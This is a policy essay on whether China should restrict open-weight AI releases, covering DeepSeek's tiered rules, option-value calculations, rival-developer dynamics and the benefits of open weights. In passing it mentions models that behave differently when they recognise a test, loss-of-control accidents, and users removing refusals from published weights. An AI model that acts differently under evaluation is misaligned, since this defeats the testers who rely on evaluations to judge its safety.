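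Other developers have taken narrower steps. Alibaba and Tencent recently announced that they would reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models to make open release safer, according to Guancha. If they succeed, the protection will be built into the weights, though cyberattack skills are hard to separate from ordinary programming skills. None of Alibaba, Tencent and Z.ai seems to have published a general rule for when it would refuse to release weights, although Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks.

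DeepSeek's policy compares its models with its competitors' models, so their restraint affects how it works. If Alibaba published a model with its full attacking skills, some of DeepSeek's L2 models could become L1. They would stay at L2 if Alibaba removed those skills first. DeepSeek's rules would therefore work better if its competitors adopted fixed red lines too.

### Did officials ask for the policy?

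No published account reports that officials asked DeepSeek to write the policy, approved it or had it taken down. The nearest sign of pressure is a new edition of the state's guidance. On 14 September 2026, TC260, a national standards committee working under the Cyberspace Administration, published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The committee warned that AI was beginning to improve itself and might develop faster than people could foresee or control. It included principles for grading risks and guidelines for companies that develop models.

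The guidance isn't binding, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that regulators could use it as a ruler to measure companies (Chen 2026, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*). A company that heard this might well write its own rules before anybody asked. DeepSeek had also just been through the Commerce Ministry's new registration procedure, and a state fund had bought a small stake in it that summer. These are reasons to suspect that officials encouraged the policy, perhaps informally, but they don't prove it.

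The European Union may have influenced DeepSeek's rules at least as much. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI uses the term "systemic risk", and DeepSeek's four areas closely match the risks listed in the code. The code, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, calls for signatories to set "clear and measurable thresholds" for each risk, which DeepSeek's unpublished margins would probably not satisfy. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers and restrict their models, so DeepSeek had a commercial reason to adopt the code's vocabulary.

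American developers were also slowing down for safety reasons. Liu reported that OpenAI had paused internal training to meet its safety standards and that Anthropic had put off training its next model from November to January. DeepSeek may have wanted to show that a company could take the same dangers seriously and still publish its weights.

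## Does promoting weight releases rule out later restraint?

DeepSeek is committed to open weights and has also written down when it would refuse to publish them. The Chinese state may find it harder to combine support with limits after encouraging publication for almost two years. A pessimist could argue that Beijing has already lost the ability to stop releases. Published weights can't be recalled, and praise and adoption make it politically harder to refuse the next release. People may also recognise a danger only after a model is public, so officials would keep approving releases until they approved one they badly wanted to withdraw.

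The argument gives good reasons to expect Beijing to act late, but it doesn't show that Beijing can't act.

### Permanent releases and the next model

Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a mathematical study of release decisions, that nobody can recall published weights and that China's rules for AI services give officials no power over copies held abroad.

Beijing can still block the next model before its weights are released, though earlier releases reduce what a block would achieve. Developers abroad can fine-tune Kimi K3, connect it to better tools or train other models on its outputs, and some of the resulting systems may have abilities that Moonshot never tested for. If the next Chinese model were only slightly better than those systems, blocking it would keep little from foreign developers. A block would achieve the most if the model were far ahead of anything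 public, which is also when officials would have the strongest reason to impose one.

### The political price of refusing

On the Trivium China podcast in July 2026, Kendra Schaefer argued that a permanent ban on exporting open models would give up the most momentum China has ever gained in technology. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in The Straits Times that a ban could hurt start-ups and research institutions abroad even more than the Chinese AI industry.

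Restraint could become harder to impose while officials are still deciding whether they want it. The Stanford economist Steven Callander (2025, *Regulating AI*) assumes that regulators learn about a technology's harms mainly by watching people use it. Meanwhile the industry grows, hires people and gains political influence. By the time regulators know which rule they want, the industry may be strong enough to block it. Callander's cautionary example is the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections.

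The argument assumes politicians who need votes, so it only partly applies to China, where a company like DeepSeek can't fund an election campaign against Xi. But an official who proposed blocking a release might still have to persuade ministries, local governments and state companies that have come to rely on open models. Even if these groups only delayed the decision by a few days, that could give a developer enough time to upload the weights.

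One of Callander's remedies is to give an agency authority over AI before the industry becomes powerful. China has partly done this by putting large models on the Commerce Ministry's draft control list, though most open releases would get an automatic licence.

Beijing has also turned against favoured companies before. The crackdown on technology firms that began in 2020 cost them more than $1 trillion in market value, according to *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, The Strategist's interview with the law professor Angela Zhang. The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech* reported Zhang's view that officials relax again after such a strict phase. Leaders who accepted a loss of that size could presumably accept whatever China would lose by keeping a few models private.

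They may be warier now, though. Zhang thinks the crackdown did little or no good and severely damaged investors' confidence, which Xi was still trying to restore in 2025. Blocking an open model might also look like breaking a promise to share AI with other countries, a problem the crackdown didn't raise.

Holding back weights may also harm China less over time. Schaefer can imagine that, within a year and a half, most businesses will choose a model and keep it for a couple of years because it does what they need. China would then lose few customers by making them wait six months for new weights. In July, Gradient Flow was already advising businesses that depend on a Chinese open model to keep a backup provider, and businesses that have one have less reason to complain about a block on releases.

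### Testing before release

Testing can show officials that a model is dangerous before it causes an accident. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. American and British testers assessed its cyber skills in between. OpenAI waited much longer with GPT-2, an early language model. Commey counts 264 days between the model's announcement and the release of its largest version.

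A hosted trial also addresses much of one economic argument against delay. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) argues that the case for holding AI back depends on how regulators learn about its harms. If harms appear only when people use a technology, a pause teaches regulators little, and faster adoption lets them find and fix problems sooner, provided the problems can still be fixed. Economic Policy's summary, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, says that an irreversible roll-out makes it harder to act on lessons from real use, and so makes reliable laboratory tests more valuable.

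A developer that offers a model as a hosted service can learn from real use and still withdraw the model. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) recommends a similar approach, gradual adoption, when society can learn about risks over time. Schaefer guesses that Beijing will allow immediate online access to new models but require a strict security assessment or licensing process before anyone can download the weights.

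A hosted trial can't reveal every danger, because some may appear only after thousands of people have altered copies of the model and combined them with other tools. People may therefore recognise some dangers too late, which is a reason to require a larger margin of safety before a model's weights are published, as Beijing still can.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists can calculate the value of postponing an irreversible decision, an idea that comes from work on the environment. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considered developments that permanently destroy a natural area. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) discussed a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners who keep the forest this year can still build the road next year, but if they cut it down and then discover that it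 was worth more than they thought, they can't get it back.

Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk, because they ignore the chance to learn something and change their plans.

The extra worth of keeping the choice open is called option value, or quasi-option value. In a later review, Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes it in a form that simplifies to

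option value = E[max(K, D)] − max(E[K], E[D])

Here K is the future benefit of keeping the forest, D is the future benefit of developing the land, and E means the average over all the possibilities. In the first term, the planners learn the facts and then choose the better action. In the second, they choose the action that looks better on average, without learning the facts. The difference is never negative, because planners who learn more can always stick with their original choice.

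Waiting has this extra value only if people learn something in the meantime. If Beijing held back a model for six months and nobody tested it, officials would face the same decision with the same information and would have lost six months of benefits.

Option value doesn't always favour waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher's warning that an irreversible action may still be worth taking, since irreversibility is one drawback to weigh against the benefits. They also distinguish what can be learned without taking the action from what can be learned only by taking it. An oil company may have to drill a well to find out whether there is oil, which is a reason to drill some wells, but biologists can study a forest's plants without cutting it down. Similarly, testers can measure an AI model's skill at writing attack code in private, but learning how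 the wider public will adapt the model may require publishing its weights.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a Chinese developer has a model, and publishing it would bring benefits worth 10. There is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it would also cause harm worth 400. The developer can publish now or wait for tests that will show for certain whether the model is dangerous. Waiting reduces the benefit from 10 to 8, because users get the model later.

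Publishing now yields, on average,

10 − 0.05 × 400 = −10

If the developer waits, it will publish only a safe model. There is a 95% chance of that, so waiting yields

0.95 × 8 = 7.6

Without tests, the best choice would be never to publish, which yields 0. The option value of waiting is therefore 7.6, and all of it comes from being able to publish after tests show the model is safe.

Waiting remains the better choice unless the chance of danger is below about 0.5%, or one model in 200. At 1%, publishing now yields 6 and waiting yields 7.92. A developer who is confident that the risk is below that 0.5% level has a good argument for immediate release, though it is hard to be that confident about a new frontier model.

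The result also depends heavily on the quality of the tests. Suppose they miss half of all dangerous models. A dangerous model that passes brings a benefit of 8 and harm of 400, a net loss of 392, so waiting yields

7.6 − 0.05 × 0.5 × 392 = −2.2

That is still much better than publishing immediately, but worse than never publishing. In this example, tests would have to catch a little over 60% of dangerous models to justify releasing the ones that pass. Nobody can assume the tests will catch that many if evaluators have only a few days or models behave differently when they recognise a test.

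### Why other developers matter

So far the example has assumed that a dangerous model stays out of circulation if the Chinese developer withholds it. Suppose instead that whenever the Chinese model is dangerous, there is a 90% chance that a rival publishes an equally dangerous one. The expected harm from the rival's model is 0.05 × 0.9 × 400 = 18, so waiting yields 7.6 − 18 = −10.4. If a second dangerous release does no further harm, publishing immediately still yields −10, which makes it slightly better than waiting even though the Chinese model is just as dangerous as before.

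| Chance that a rival publishes an equally dangerous model | Publishing now | Waiting for tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −10 | 7.6 |
| 50% | −10 | −2.4 |
| 88% | −10 | −10 |
| 90% | −10 | −10.4 |

In this way, two countries could both publish because each expected the other to, and each would end up with −10 instead of the 7.6 they could have had. But if each were confident that the other would wait, neither would gain by publishing first. An agreement would therefore need to persuade each government that the other was likely to comply, but it would not need to make either act against its own interests. In this example, waiting is the better choice for a country if the chance that its rival will wait is above 12%.

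Holding back a dangerous model is harder when there are many developers. If five rivals each had an independent 35% chance of publishing one, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.65⁵, or about 88%. A single company can do little about this, but China's government can instruct DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai at the same time. It is therefore in a better position to hold back a dangerous model than any one Chinese company. It would still need other governments to restrain developers in the United States, France and elsewhere.

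In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall reports that Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that limits on American developers alone would keep capable models away from malicious users. The example supports his doubt about limits that one country adopts alone, and it also shows how much an agreement could change. Hall's article appeared in September 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi were about to meet and seemed likely to discuss AI safety. The University of Cologne's *A new paper by Angela Huyue Zhang* concludes from Zhang's work that international dialogue on safety is more urgent because Chinese AI regulation keeps shifting.

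A useful agreement could still allow open releases. The governments could promise to test the strongest models before anyone publishes the weights and to warn each other about what they find. If a country published a model in breach of the agreement, the others would easily see it, but it would be too late to undo the release. Governments would therefore need a way to check the tests beforehand, and companies may be reluctant to give a foreign government access to an unreleased model.

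### Whether American developers will meet the dangers first

Several Chinese experts have suggested to Webster that there is reason for calm because Chinese models trail the best American ones. If advanced AI produces some extraordinary danger, American developers should encounter it first. Beijing could watch what happens and then block the Chinese models that were about to reach the same level. Webster adds that officials might instead learn from the American response and allow open releases to continue with specific protections.

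This makes sense as far as it goes. A country that is behind gets to see some of its rival's accidents. But the warning helps only if people recognise and report the danger, and Beijing acts on the report, before an equally capable Chinese model is public. If the gap is *g* months, recognition and disclosure take *d* months and the official response takes *s* months, Beijing has enough time only when

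d + s < g

In recent tests, the gap in cyber skills was roughly four to seven months. UK AISI treats it as time for defenders who can already use the best closed models to prepare. The gap could shrink quickly if a Chinese developer found a better training method, and it may differ between skills.

American developers also have to tell people what they find. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos's hacking ability in April 2026, which gave Chinese officials a clear warning. The break-in at Hugging Face is a less reassuring example. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI used only internally, Commey reports. In July, OpenAI linked the attack to its own tests, but it did not publish the investigation that identified the model until 26 August. A similar accident that stayed inside a company's own network might never become public. American companies could also have commercial or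 legal reasons to disclose little, and their government might classify the most alarming results.

Some harms would take too long to appear. If someone used an American model to start developing a pathogen, the work might take so long that an equivalent Chinese model would be public before anyone noticed. Other dangers might arise only because people had altered the weights, and American companies that keep their weights private would be unlikely to discover those first.

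The other uncertainty is how quickly Chinese officials would act. The Commerce Ministry published its draft control list six months after Anthropic announced Mythos and seems not to have finalised it by early December, so making the rule has already taken longer than the gap. But officials could telephone a founder within a day, without a new rule. The follower argument is reasonable if Beijing is prepared to act informally on an early warning, but much weaker if it waits for a regulation.

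Schaefer also expects the ministry to approve releases slowly. It delayed export licences for rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, even when the buyer, the seller and the top leadership all wanted the sales. She also recalls that a separate system for approving data exports stalled for two and a half years. Regulators had no good definition of "safe" data, just as there is no settled definition of a safe AI model, and they stopped approving anything because nobody wanted to be responsible for a mistake.

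Slow officials could therefore help or hinder restraint, depending on what happens when they do nothing. If developers need explicit approval, a nervous official can keep a model private by not acting on the application, but if approval is automatic, the official has to intervene to stop the release.

### What might trigger a clampdown

Webster considers four developments that could turn Beijing against open releases, and he has doubts about each.

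Webster thinks the government is unlikely to ban open models over the common suggestion that they will help dissidents evade censorship and organise against the Party. Anyone who wants to reach large numbers of people in China has to use platforms that verify identities and monitor posts, however good their AI model is. If discontent were strong enough to overwhelm the police, he argues, the government would be in danger with or without AI. His argument is persuasive, and it means we can learn little about when officials would block weights from their long experience of political censorship.

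A sharp increase in hacking ability is more plausible. Webster thinks officials might not want criminals and hostile groups to have a Chinese model as capable as Mythos. Such a model could endanger China's own systems. If attackers used it abroad, China's reputation might suffer as it did in the recriminations over Covid. Andrew Polk, who hosts the Trivium China podcast, made the same comparison, and Schaefer replied that China would do whatever it took to avoid such an outcome.

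But China was already vulnerable to foreign hackers before language models existed, and Webster finds it hard to say what new ability would change officials' view. He asks whether any attackers have the skill, computing power and desire to harm China and lack only a better open model. If few do, Beijing might tolerate a model whose benchmark results look alarming.

Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, expects how capable a model is to matter more. He told the South China Morning Post in early July that as open-weight models approach the cyber and biological risks of Mythos, China may make "the same calculation as the US" and judge them too dangerous to release, especially in open form (Shen, 2026). Beijing then allowed Moonshot to publish Kimi K3, but this is weak evidence against his prediction because the tests showed Kimi K3 well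 behind the best American models at cyberattack. Beijing's response to a Chinese model that matched Mythos would be a fairer test.

Biological or chemical risks could also change leaders' minds. Webster imagines a demonstration, hopefully in a laboratory, that a language model had helped someone develop a new pathogen or chemical agent. Officials might respond by blocking the most advanced open releases, or they might tell developers to remove dangerous material from the training data and train models to refuse certain requests. He thinks Beijing could well decide that these safeguards are enough. They would protect a hosted service better than published weights, since anyone with the weights can undo the refusals, and an official who understood this might still insist on keeping the weights private.

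The remaining possibility is an accident at an American company involving loss of control or other unintended behaviour. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations told Webster that a major incident could lead Beijing to stop the most advanced open releases without closing all of them. Schaefer thinks a serious security breach could even lead both governments to require approval for every model release, and she regards Chinese regulators as exceptionally averse to risk.

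Nguyen's version seems more likely as a lasting policy, because Beijing could keep most of the economic benefits by restricting only the strongest models. A broader freeze could come first, while officials worked out which models were dangerous.

Webster also questions why foreigners expect a clampdown. American scholars spent years asking when China would democratise as it grew richer, and he suspects that waiting for Beijing to ban open models may be a similar mistake. His warning applies to every prediction here, so it is safer to identify events that would give officials a reason to act than to assume they would act.

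### The case for open weights, and where it fails

This matters mainly because open weights have real benefits, which Beijing would lose by forbidding them. A government that ignored those benefits would restrict too many models.

Published weights give defenders a tool that nobody can take away. After the break-in, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. According to Commey, commercial models had refused to examine the attack commands and malicious code. Running GLM-5.2 on its own machines also let Hugging Face avoid sharing the evidence with any outside company. Academic researchers have similar trouble. Hanna Foerster of the University of Cambridge told Hall that some companies give special access to people who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. UK AISI needs published weights for some of its safety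 research.

Commey's model shows how to work out who gains most. Suppose a group would otherwise find an equally useful model at a rate of λ per year. If the model is worth *q* to that group, releasing it increases the group's expected capability after *t* years by

q × e^(−λt)

Commey's illustrative rates of finding a substitute are 0.95 for well-equipped attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, a release would have added 0.39*q* for those attackers and 0.50*q* for the defenders, because more of the attackers would have found a substitute anyway. That difference supports releasing the model. But petty criminals, who have little chance of finding a substitute, would gain almost all of *q*. And if defenders found substitutes faster than well-equipped attackers, a release would help those attackers more than the defenders.

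This benefit doesn't justify a release when defenders can't use the model in time. A bank can patch its software in days, though many organisations take much longer, but there is no comparable patch to protect people from a new virus. The benefit also doesn't justify a release when defenders can get the same help privately. Commey suggests giving critical organisations a vetted copy of the model, which the developer need not publish, or giving identified responders an emergency mode that doesn't refuse their requests.

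Developers could also give selected defenders a copy first and publish the weights later. With Commey's illustrative rates, a two-week head start would give a typical defender only about a 9% chance of getting protection running before attackers had an equivalent model. Six months would raise the chance to about 60%. A short delay therefore mainly helps defenders who have already prepared.

Open weights also spread power, because anyone who has them can keep using the model after a hosted version is switched off. A company or government that can switch off a hosted model has great influence over everyone who depends on it, as Anthropic's customers discovered in June 2026. Stoica questions whether a few companies should control the most powerful AI systems, and many people who don't share his doubts about restrictions would agree with him on this.

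The largest models aren't equally useful to everyone. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3, so a small hospital may be allowed to use the model but unable to run it. Spreading power among competing developers can prevent any one of them from dominating the market, but it is a poor safeguard against a single user who could do enormous harm, such as by releasing a pathogen.

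The remaining argument is that many releases add little risk. If attackers already have a substitute, withholding another model may hinder defenders more than attackers. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face adds that safety increasingly depends on the system around a model, such as which files an AI agent can open and whether it runs in an isolated environment. This is a good reason not to judge a release by the model's abilities alone. However, whoever downloads the weights also chooses the surrounding system, so a careful hospital and a criminal can give the same model very different permissions.

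The low-risk argument fails for the first open model with a dangerous ability, because people who rely on open models previously had no substitute for it. The argument can also mislead when developers apply it one release at a time, since many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. DeepSeek's tiers have the same weakness.

Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards gave the best result in 44% of them, early access for defenders followed by publication in 31%, keeping the model hosted in 18%, and release with minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares are not probabilities, and they change with the assumptions. Hosting's share rose to 32% when Commey allowed a wider range of values. Anyone using the comparison must also supply their own estimate of the harm from an irreversible catastrophe, so Beijing can't use the results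 to decide how heavily to weigh it.

The results suggest that a government would be wrong to publish everything or nothing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise proposes a tiered system that bases decisions on demonstrated safety and the circumstances of the release. Developers could share capable models under the right conditions and withhold them when there is a credible threat of misuse. Such a system would let Beijing keep promoting most open models and still refuse a few, provided that officials could identify those few before the weights were public.
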